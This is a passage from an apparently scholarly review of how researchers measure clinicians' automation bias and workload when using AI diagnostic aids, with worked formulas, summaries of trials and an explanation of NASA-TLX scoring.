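All these measures assume that clinicians either accept or reject the advice. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that the response is often less clear-cut. A doctor may take one item from a language model's list of diagnoses, or follow part of a treatment recommendation because the patient is deteriorating. She may also accept a wrong diagnosis and order a test that reveals the right one. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest having radiologists write their diagnosis as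 free text, as they would for a real patient, instead of asking whether they accept the software's answer. Free text takes more work to score, but it allows for partial influence.

### Advice on a numerical scale

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the clinician moves. The weight of advice is

$$\frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}.$$

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells are tumour cells, the aid estimates 40%, and she settles on 30%. Her weight of advice is (30 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.5. A value of 0 would mean that she kept her first estimate, and 1 would mean that she adopted the aid's estimate.

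Moving halfway is usually sensible when the advice is independent of one's own estimate and about as accurate as it. A high weight is therefore not evidence of bias in itself. The weight also doesn't show whether the change led to an error. If the true figure is 18%, the pathologist who moves from 20% to 30% crosses the 25% line and makes an error. If she moves from 5% to 20% after advice of 35%, the weight is also 0.5, but she stays on the correct side of the line. Researchers can get closer to measuring bias by calculating the weight separately for accurate and inaccurate advice.

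If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. It can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A pathologist who goes from 20% to 50% after advice of 40% has a weight of 1.5, and one who retreats to 10% has a weight of −0.5. Many researchers pull such values back to 1 or 0, which, as Rosbach and colleagues note, can hide the true size of the effect. They used a normalised version instead:

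$$\frac{|\text{final} - \text{first}|}{|\text{final} - \text{advice}| + |\text{final} - \text{first}|}.$$

The normalised version always lies between 0 and 1, but it loses the direction of movement. The pathologist who moved away from the advice, from 20% to 10%, scores 0.25, the same as if she had moved a quarter of the way towards it. If her first estimate already matched the advice and she then changed her mind for some other reason, she scores 0.5. The measure is undefined only when all three numbers are identical. Because it counts movement in any direction as reliance, ordinary inconsistency between two readings can inflate it.

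Another option is to estimate the weight from all the answers together. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a model of the form

$$\text{final}_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{first}_{ij} + \beta_2\,\text{advice}_{ij} + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $i$ is the pathologist and $j$ the image. The coefficient $\beta_2$ shows how strongly final estimates follow the advice, for a given first estimate. Pathologist and software look at the same image, though, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together, which makes it harder to separate the influence of each.

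The term $u_i$ makes this a mixed-effects model by allowing for each pathologist's general tendency to give higher or lower final estimates. Without it, the analysis would treat 560 estimates from 28 people as if they came from 560 people, and the results would look more certain than they are. The same problem arises with images, since one misleading image can lead many pathologists to err. Adding a term for each image would help researchers judge whether a result is likely to hold for new images as well as new pathologists. For right-or-wrong answers, researchers can use a similar model that predicts the probability of an error.

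### Separating judgment from willingness to follow

A clinician may adopt many wrong answers because she can't tell good advice from bad, or because she is willing to follow almost any advice. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, has a separate measure for each.

Take the 40 cases in the invented study in which the first answer and the advice disagreed. Clinicians followed the advice in 80% of the cases where it was right and 40% of those where it was wrong. Let $z$ convert a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is then

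$$d' = z(0.80) - z(0.40) = 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09.$$

This is sensitivity to the quality of the advice, not the share of sick patients whom a test flags. It would be zero if clinicians followed right and wrong advice equally often. The response criterion, $c$, measures willingness to follow:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(0.80) + z(0.40)] = -0.29.$$

A negative value means that clinicians lean towards following the aid, and a positive value means that they lean towards their own answer.

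Suppose a second group of clinicians follows 90% of the right advice and 57% of the wrong advice. Its sensitivity is the same as the first group's, but its criterion is −0.73. Its rate of negative consultations is much worse, at 57% against 40%. Yet both groups would end up right in about 29 of the 40 disagreements, because the second group's extra corrections almost exactly offset its extra errors. Which group is preferable depends on which errors do more harm.

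Researchers can apply the same measures to the diagnoses themselves, to see whether an aid helps readers tell diseased scans from healthy ones or makes them more willing to call any scan abnormal. The simple formulas assume that people's impressions of each kind of case follow bell curves of equal width. They also fail when a rate is 0% or 100%, which happens easily in small studies.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, take a different route to a similar separation. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same first answers and the same advice, and who chooses between them as well as possible. For the invented study, the comparison looks like this:

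| | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always using the better of clinician and aid | 80 |
| Clinicians' actual performance | 84 |
| Best possible if following the aid equally often | 94 |
| Best possible | 95 |

The ideal decision-maker gets 95 cases right because either the clinician or the aid was right in all but five. She follows the aid in 25 of the 40 disagreements, while the clinicians followed it in 26. By Guo's definition the clinicians over-rely on the aid, but following it once too often loses them only one right answer. They lost the other ten by following it in the wrong cases. Telling these clinicians to trust the aid less would therefore achieve very little, and they need help recognising when it is wrong.

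Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school entrance questions with AI advice. Most of the participants' lost performance came from failing to distinguish good advice from bad. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much, and participants did follow it too often, but this accounted for little of the loss.

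The ideal of 95 is too high because it relies on hindsight. A scan may show no sign that the aid has misread it. Guo and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper bound and calculate a lower one by grouping similar cases and choosing the better adviser for each group. If no available information helped, the best policy in the invented study would be to follow the aid every time, which would get 80 cases right. The clinicians' 84 suggests that they know something useful, although a difference of four cases could also be due to chance.

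This approach can count some errors as worse than others. The aid in the invented study corrects 20 errors and causes six. If each new error did more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a corrected one would have done, the aid would increase total harm even though it made clinicians more accurate. That could happen if the new errors were missed cancers and the corrected ones were unnecessary repeat scans.

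### Observing how clinicians check

Researchers can detect automation bias from final answers only when the aid is wrong, but they can learn from the other cases too if they record how clinicians check the aid's advice. In simulated prescribing, for example, the software can log whether a participant opened the drug reference that would confirm or contradict an alert. A clinician who never opens the reference takes the same risk whether or not the alert is correct.

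Opening a reference doesn't prove that someone has taken it in. Eye tracking gives a little more detail. If a radiologist misses a tumour that the AI didn't mark, it can show whether she never looked at that part of the image, glanced at it or looked at it for some time. A long look followed by a wrong answer suggests that she saw the tumour but misjudged it, and telling radiologists to search more thoroughly wouldn't prevent that kind of error.

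Decision time is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a clinician who decides faster with an aid may have skipped a necessary check or avoided an unnecessary search. To distinguish between these, researchers need to know how long unaided clinicians take on the same cases and whether the faster clinicians make more errors.

Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for these measures. Raees and Papangelis note that people may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

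### Agreement and override rates in live use

Once an aid is in use, the easiest figures to collect are how often clinicians agree with it or override it. These figures cannot show automation bias unless the right answers are also known.

In the invented study, the aid is right in 80 of 100 cases, and clinicians' final answers agree with it in 86. Clinicians who agreed with it in all 80 cases where it was right and 6 where it was wrong would be 94% accurate. Clinicians who agreed in 66 cases where it was right and all 20 where it was wrong would be only 66% accurate, but a manager could not tell the two groups apart by their agreement rate, which would be 86% for both.

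High override rates are just as ambiguous. If staff in the Boston hospitals had been able to see the sepsis model's alerts, a nurse with perfect judgment would have overridden about 85% of them. Timing can also distort the figures. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that advice is superfluous if it appears after a clinician has entered an order, so her agreement would not show that it influenced her. An override log may not record omission errors, because there was no alert to accept or dismiss.

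The correct diagnosis is hard to establish. Doctors usually take a biopsy only when a scan looks suspicious to someone, so a cancer that both the radiologist and the software missed may go undetected for months or years. The diagnosis in the patient's record is also an unreliable standard, because the software may have influenced it.

A hospital can ask experts who have not seen the aid's output to review a random sample of all cases. Reviewing only the overrides would take less work, but in the invented study it would miss 11 of the 16 final errors, because in those 11 the clinician and the aid gave the same wrong answer. A random sample would include such errors, but the experts could not tell the six that the aid caused from the five that clinicians would have made anyway, unless the hospital also had a record of what clinicians decide without the aid.

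## What trials with clinicians have found

Hospitals rarely know what their clinicians would have decided without an aid. Researchers can find out by having some participants work without one, and the best-known estimate of the harm from wrong advice comes from four studies that did this.

### The 26% estimate

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt covered 74 studies in their 2012 review and reported that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Goddard shows how she calculated the figure in her doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012). Later writers sometimes credit the figure to other work. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, for example, cites a 2014 paper by the same researchers.

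In three of the four studies, clinicians interpreted electrocardiograms, some with a wrong computer reading and some with none. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in computer-generated or handwritten drug infusion orders for children. Participants with wrong advice made the wrong decision 231 times out of 427 (54%), compared with 172 out of 407 (42%) for those without it. After weighting the studies, Goddard estimated the relative increase in wrong decisions at 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 44%. Wrong advice led to about 12 extra wrong decisions per 100, on top of the 42 that clinicians would have made anyway.

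The extra errors could matter a great deal to patients. In one of the electrocardiogram studies, 17 of 56 residents who saw a wrong reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 residents who didn't see the reading.

Goddard also found studies in which automation bias could have appeared but did not. In one by Moberg, image-reading software marked false targets that generally differed from the ones people mistook for real, so readers found them fairly easy to dismiss. This suggests that the number of errors an aid makes is a poor guide to the harm it does, because clinicians find it harder to catch an error they might have made themselves than an absurd one.

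Software that sometimes misleads clinicians can still help them overall. In a study by Westbrook, clinicians answered correctly 29% of the time before using an information system and 50% of the time afterwards, even though 7% of cases went from right to wrong.

### Does experience protect clinicians?

In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated images on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, which the researchers had in fact simulated. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with AI and once without. The AI sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The mammography figures below come from *Augmentation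 or erosion*.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion → wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable: no AI → false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

In both studies, the least experienced readers were the most easily misled. False marks did not affect the most experienced readers of brain scans, but even very experienced radiologists misread most mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

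The mammography falls are larger partly because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, while the aneurysm study compared false marks with no AI. However, each percentage in the aneurysm study's column is based on only 30 ratings. The kind of error probably mattered too, because some of the false marks were on harmless variations in the arteries, which an experienced reader can learn to recognise.

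More experienced clinicians are not always more resistant to AI advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a Vanderbilt University scoping review of 45 studies, found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than inexperienced ones, but the results were inconsistent. A small benefit doesn't show that a clinician is sceptical, because someone who already gets most cases right has less to gain from good advice.

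The choice of outcome also affects how much harm a study finds. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology trainees on simulated breast-imaging cases, some with wrong estimates of the patient's risk. The wrong estimates did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the trainees' BI-RADS ratings. But in 19.4% of the cases they rated correctly, trainees changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. Scoring only the ratings would have missed these changes.

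### Wrong advice about whole patients

In a randomised experiment published in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested clinicians on written cases of hospital patients. Systematically biased AI recommendations reduced the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, according to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026).

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment with 259 clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure, a dangerous loss of lung function. A patient may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of the three, or none. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so every case required three decisions.

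Each clinician judged nine patients from a pool of 45 real cases, the first three without AI and the other six with an AI score from 0 to 100 for each condition. In three of those six, at least one score was potentially misleading. On the conditions with misleading scores, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the scores. Accuracy fell by 10 percentage points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but the study was too small to test that difference.

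Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other half received recommendations without deliberate errors.

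*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares physicians who received flawed advice on three of six cases with physicians who received sound advice on all six. Reasoning scores averaged 73.3% in the group given flawed advice and 84.9% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Because both groups received sound advice on the other three cases, the difference on the cases with flawed advice was probably about twice as large. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group given flawed advice and 90.5% in the other group.

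The trial had no unaided group, which is one reason for the dispute over whether it measured automation bias. The errors affected physicians despite their 20 hours of training. Both groups had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

### When clinicians ignore good advice

By contrast, AI predictions for chest X-rays brought no improvement on average in the study of 227 radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues, which Rajpurkar presented at the transplant symposium. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and overlooked the overlap between the AI's information and their own.

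People can trust an AI too much when they overlook the overlap between its evidence and their own. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and suspects pneumonia, and the AI then reports a high probability of pneumonia because of the same shadow. She should become more confident, but less so than if an independent blood test had supported her suspicion. If she treats the AI's report as independent evidence, she counts the shadow twice. The same radiologist can therefore adjust too little when the AI contradicts her and become too confident when it agrees.

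Physicians have also failed to benefit from a language model that outperformed them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to the model. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it.

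Some apparent automation bias is due to case difficulty. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), physicians reading images were much less accurate when the AI was wrong than when it was right, but physicians without AI did about equally badly on the cases the AI got wrong. Those images were probably hard for everyone, although non-radiologists did seem more vulnerable to the AI's errors than radiologists. The drop in accuracy alone is therefore not strong evidence that physicians trusted the AI too much. Qazi's trial avoids this problem because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the cases were not selected for being hard.

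The disagreement extends beyond medicine. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of people making decisions with AI. Even among studies where the AI offered a single suggestion for the user to accept or reject, some found automation bias in experts and others did not. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute the conflicting results to poorly described tasks, missing context and too little testing with the system's intended users. Results from volunteers doing an unfamiliar task may not apply to doctors, who can draw on medical knowledge when they assess a patient.

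*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study of both problems. In it, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with links to sources and could change their own answers. The researchers did not plant errors in the model's answers. From the reported counts, the model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%, a much lower share than in Qazi's or Jabbour's experiments.

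Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. Only 17 of those 23 changes came after wrong advice from the model. In the other six, the physician abandoned a right answer that the model had also given.

Physicians who were right at first gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where the model was wrong. Physicians who were wrong at first failed to adopt the model's answer in 61 of the 171 cases (36%) where it was right. The two rates were almost equal, but the model gave good advice much more often than bad, so physicians lost far more right answers by relying on it too little than by relying on it too much. Making them more suspicious of everything the model produced would probably have lowered their accuracy. Over-reliance might still be the worse problem if its errors would have led to more dangerous treatment,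 which multiple-choice questions can't measure.

### Hiding predictions that may be wrong

To avoid misleading clinicians, software can withhold the predictions that seem most likely to be wrong and ask clinicians to decide those cases themselves. This is called selective prediction. Developers often estimate its benefit by combining old records of human and AI decisions, assuming that clinicians will act as if there were no AI whenever it withholds a prediction.

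Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption with the other half of their participants. For them, the software replaced every wrong prediction with a message that it was deferring to the clinician. These are the results for the conditions with misleading scores:

| | No AI | Misleading scores shown | Misleading scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
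| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores stopped clinicians from overtreating patients, but they still missed as many necessary treatments as when they saw misleading scores. For respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

The clinicians may have taken a deferral as a negative prediction, although the researchers had tried to prevent this by making participants confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" when it deferred. Or the predictions still on the screen may have made the predicted conditions come to mind more easily. If the software reports that pneumonia is likely and defers on heart failure, the clinician may settle on pneumonia and stop looking for other conditions. In either case, the effect resembles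 an omission error.

These results overstate, in one respect, how well the method would work in practice. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so every wrong prediction was withheld and only about one in nine of the withheld predictions was right. Real software would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so it would show some wrong predictions and withhold more correct ones.

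The overall benefit is also uncertain. The 55% accuracy was not significantly different from the 62% without AI. The main analysis compared each group with unaided work, so it did not test the five-point gain over showing the misleading scores. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue or practice may also have affected the comparison with unaided work.

The 78 participants who had used decision-support tools before returned to their unaided accuracy when the software deferred, while the other 181 recovered only 3 of the 12 points they had lost. People may learn what a deferral means by using such tools. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was not designed to separate the effects of experience, age and profession.

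### Telling clinicians how far to trust an answer

A less drastic approach is to show every answer with an estimate of its reliability. Goddard describes a 2006 study by McGuirl in which people relied on an aid more appropriately when it showed an updated confidence figure with each piece of advice than when it showed one fixed figure for the whole system.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a similar idea with 72 AI-trained physicians. As in Qazi's trial, they could consult ChatGPT on six written cases, and three of its recommendations contained deliberate errors. All the physicians faced the same errors, but half also received two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from the judgments of three language models from different families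 and shown with a red, amber or green light.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or about as large as the damage in Qazi's trial. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. I expect most of the benefit came from the second, because a physician can't tell from one overall accuracy figure which three recommendations are wrong.

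The second cue also has a weakness, because it is another AI opinion. If the three models share ChatGPT's mistake, the light will be green when the physician most needs a warning. Researchers who insert errors by hand are unlikely to choose mistakes that several models share, so the cue may work less well on errors that arise naturally.

### Explanations and sources

Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing, though they should help if they let a clinician see where the reasoning goes wrong. In the *JAMA* experiment, visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased recommendations. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained substantial errors. The scoping review from Vanderbilt University concluded that explanations can increase trust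 in wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

The best result for explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with images and a short description. One group worked unaided, and the other three each saw GPT-4's answer in a different format. A step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by 12.2 points over unaided work. A plain diagnosis raised it by 5 points and a list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but both of these smaller gains could have been due to chance.

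Part of the advantage may have come from more accurate answers. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it explained its reasoning step by step, in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, and in 65% when it listed possible diagnoses and only the first counted. These differences were not statistically significant over 20 cases, but all the radiologists in a group saw the same 20 outputs, so one extra correct output could help all of them. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers would have to keep the diagnosis the same and change only the reasoning shown with it.

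Links to sources also help physicians when the model is right and mislead them when it is wrong. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each source supported the model's answer. When physicians had first missed a correct answer that the model gave, they adopted it 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they did not. When they had first been right and the model was wrong, they gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the model's, and in 2 of 25 if they did not.

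The physicians made these judgments themselves, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. Physicians already persuaded by the model may have been more willing to see support in an ambiguous source. Checking a source only helps if the clinician can tell whether it applies to the question, because a passage that looks relevant can be attached to a wrong answer.

### Training and answering first

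Training has had mixed results. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that teaching people about automation bias, exposing them to automation failures and prompting them to verify advice have had little success so far. In Goddard's review, the evidence that training helps was clearer for complacency than for automation bias. The review also found conflicting results on accountability. In two studies, holding people accountable for their decisions made them more vigilant, but in a third, only people who already felt accountable made fewer errors.

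Software design may be easier to change than users' attitudes. Goddard cites a study by Berner and colleagues in which people were more likely to follow wrong advice when the screen displayed it prominently. Another, an aviation experiment by Sarter, suggested that imperfect software does less harm when it reports the state of a system than when it recommends an action. If this also holds in clinics, software might do less harm by reporting that a patient's lactate is rising than by recommending treatment for sepsis.

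There is only weak evidence that asking clinicians for their own judgment first, a popular safeguard, reduces anchoring. The trial by Everett and colleagues found no significant overall difference in scores between physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis and those who saw it first. The observed difference was about 3 points, but the trial could reliably detect only differences of 10 points or more. After the physicians who answered first saw the analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

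The physicians' answers also influenced the AI's list of diagnoses. In a sample of transcripts, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where the physician had answered first, compared with 3% where the AI had gone first. A physician could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation. Software could avoid this by producing its analysis before it receives the clinician's answer and showing the analysis afterwards.

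Everett's trial did not include deliberate errors in the AI's analysis, so it could not measure how well answering before or after seeing that analysis protects clinicians against such errors. In Chanda's study, all the physicians answered before seeing the model's answer, but they still changed more than a third of their correct answers when the model gave a different one.

### From written cases to live care

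Most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis use fixed written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. The case descriptions in Spitzer's experiment averaged 55 words. A doctor seeing a patient also has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Written cases mostly miss the harm from an early wrong suggestion, which could steer those choices and leave her without the evidence that would have shown it was wrong.

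These experiments may exaggerate other kinds. A participant who will receive a gift card for finishing a survey has less reason to check an answer than a doctor responsible for a patient. The participant also can't call a colleague or examine the patient again the next morning. An experiment that lasts an hour can't show how trust changes over months of use.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked how often radiologists in a large US health system rejected an AI's positive findings over time. The AI checked scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and moved suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's queue with an orange alert. The study covered 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second.

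The clinicians may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit both explanations.

When the AI found no clot, radiologists agreed 97% of the time. This figure is almost no help in judging how heavily they relied on the AI or how often they made omission errors, because clots that the AI misses may be rare. If 2% of unflagged scans contained a clot, radiologists who found every one would still agree with the AI 98% of the time, and those who found none would agree 100% of the time.

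Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, some must have relied on the AI too much or too little. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also tracked how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's alerts. Radiologists who did this a moderate amount agreed with 91% of positive findings, compared with 81% among both those who did it least and those who did it most. Some radiologists may have disagreed because they ignored the alerts, and others because they examined them closely.

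Follow-up scans helped only a little, because just 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, a radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in live care that looked for signs that doctors were copying an AI. It compared the clinical notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could not reliably tell the notes apart, and they did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against automation bias, because a physician who followed the chatbot only in the few cases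 where it was wrong would leave notes much like everyone else's.

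## How clinician workload is measured

Two studies that find software reduced clinicians' workload may have measured different things. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* gives its participants' "workload", in a table describing them, as an average of 36.5 visits per week. Other researchers use the word to mean how hard clinicians feel they are working.

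Much of this research concerns ambient scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note. Scribes account for 13 of the 21 studies that Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) reviewed in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*. A scribe gives no advice about the patient, so it is not an AI decision aid, but researchers measure its effect on workload with the same tools.

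### Five things called workload

The number of cases is how many patients, scans or messages a clinician handles, and time per case is how long each one takes. Mental workload is how much the work demands of the clinician's limited attention and memory. Verification burden is the extra work of checking an aid's output. Burnout is a lasting state of exhaustion and detachment from work.

A decision aid can reduce the number of cases a clinician reads but increase her mental workload. For example, a radiologist might read 100 chest X-rays in a session. Sixty are plainly normal and take a minute each, and 40 are difficult and take four minutes each, for a total of 220 minutes. If her hospital lets software handle the 60 normal ones alone, much as Rajpurkar has proposed, and fills the hour saved with another 15 difficult ones, she reads 55 X-rays in the same 220 minutes. Her caseload has fallen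 by 45%, but she no longer gets easy cases between hard ones and will probably find the session more tiring. If the software also marks a suspicious area on each remaining image, and she takes a minute to check each mark, the session takes another 55 minutes.

Time and mental workload can also change separately. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to neither. Users of one scribe, DAX Copilot, reported a lower task load than the control group but did not spend significantly less time on their notes.

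Burnout needs a separate questionnaire, and the standard one is the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which includes scales for emotional exhaustion and for depersonalisation, a detached attitude towards patients. None of the studies in Gong's review used the full inventory, and some used a single question. Burnout is a poor measure of one aid's effect over a few weeks because it depends on many other things, such as staffing and nights on call.

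### The NASA Task Load Index

The most widely used questionnaire for measuring mental workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), originally designed for aerospace work. A person rates a task from 0 to 100 on six scales. The ratings below are for an imaginary doctor who has just worked through a hard diagnosis with a language model.

| Scale | What she rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
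|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding and remembering the task took | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed the pace was | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | How well she did, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work to do that well | 65 | 4 | 260 |
| Frustration | How discouraged, irritated or stressed she felt | 55 | 1 | 55 |
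| Total | | 300 | 15 | 925 |

The performance scale is easy to misread because a high rating means the task went badly. A doctor who marks 90 to show she did well raises her workload score by mistake.

The weights come from a second step. The doctor compares the scales two at a time and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. Six scales make 15 pairs:

$$\binom{6}{2} = \frac{6 \times 5}{2} = 15.$$

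A scale's weight is the number of times she picked it. She chose mental demand in all five of its pairs and physical demand in none. Her weighted score is

$$\frac{925}{15} \approx 61.7.$$

The unweighted version, often called the raw TLX, leaves out the comparisons and averages the six ratings:

$$\frac{300}{6} = 50.$$

Her weighted score is higher because she gave the most weight to the two scales she rated highest. Her low physical rating reduces the plain average but does not affect the weighted score.

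The unweighted version has become much more common because it is quicker and simpler, according to *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, a study of infusion pumps. *Work demands and physical activity in hospital employees* reports that its scores correlate strongly with weighted ones. This means both versions put tasks in much the same order, but their scores can still differ by more than 10 points, as they do here.

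### Physician Task Load

Physician Task Load, which researchers have used to study burnout, is a four-item version of the NASA Task Load Index. It adds the ratings for mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand and effort to give a score from 0 to 400. A doctor who rated these items 70, 10, 60 and 65 would score 205.

*Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability as a Predictor of Task Load* (Melnick, Harry and colleagues, 2020) explains that the other two scales, frustration and performance, were left out because physicians' answers to them clustered with their answers to the burnout questions. Including them would have made the workload score partly a measure of burnout, so a correlation between the two scores would have been weak evidence that workload and burnout are related.

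Melnick and colleagues asked physicians to rate the task load of a typical working day from the past week or two, rather than of a single task. That rating covers much work that software doesn't affect. Physicians who found their record system easier to use reported a lower task load, but usability explained only about 3% of the variation. An aid that a doctor uses for two cases a day could make those cases much harder without noticeably changing her score.

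*Physician Task Load and the Risk of Burnout Among US Physicians* (Harry, Sinsky and colleagues, 2021) reports an average task load score of 260.9 in a national survey of US physicians. A score 40 points lower was associated with 33% lower odds of burnout. Melnick and colleagues cite the difference as 10 points, but their own model supports 40. Each extra point in that model multiplies the odds of burnout by 1.009, so a score 10 points lower would mean odds about 9% lower, and a score 40 points lower would mean odds about 30% lower.

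Neither analysis shows that reducing task load would prevent burnout, because the physicians reported both in the same survey, and an exhausted doctor may rate an ordinary day as more demanding.

### Measures that do not depend on ratings

Researchers can also look for signs of mental workload in clinicians' behavior and physical responses. In a secondary-task test, a clinician does her usual work while also doing something simple, such as pressing a button when she hears a tone. If she responds more slowly with the aid than without it, the aid has probably left her with less attention to spare. But she may keep responding quickly by neglecting her main task. Listening for a tone may also interfere very little with reading a scan, because one uses hearing and the other sight. Few hospitals would accept this distraction while clinicians treat real patients.

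Pupils widen slightly during mental effort, but they react much more strongly to light. An aid that opens a bright panel in a dark reading room could make a radiologist's pupils narrow even as her work gets harder.

Heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, tends to shrink under mental strain. It also changes with breathing, posture, speech and movement, so it is more useful for someone sitting at a workstation than for a nurse walking between beds. Researchers usually need at least a few minutes of recording to get a stable value, so they can't easily link a change to one alert.

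Eye tracking shows how often a clinician looks back and forth between the decision aid's output and the patient's record. Frequent switching may mean that the output is hard to check, or only that the screen is badly arranged.

Health-record logs are the easiest source to collect, because the software already stores the time of each action. The results depend on which actions researchers choose as the start and end of a task. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured reading time from when a clinician last opened a message to when they began a reply, and writing time from then until they sent it. Both measures included interruptions, such as phone calls, and the researchers excluded only times above 3,000 seconds (50 minutes).

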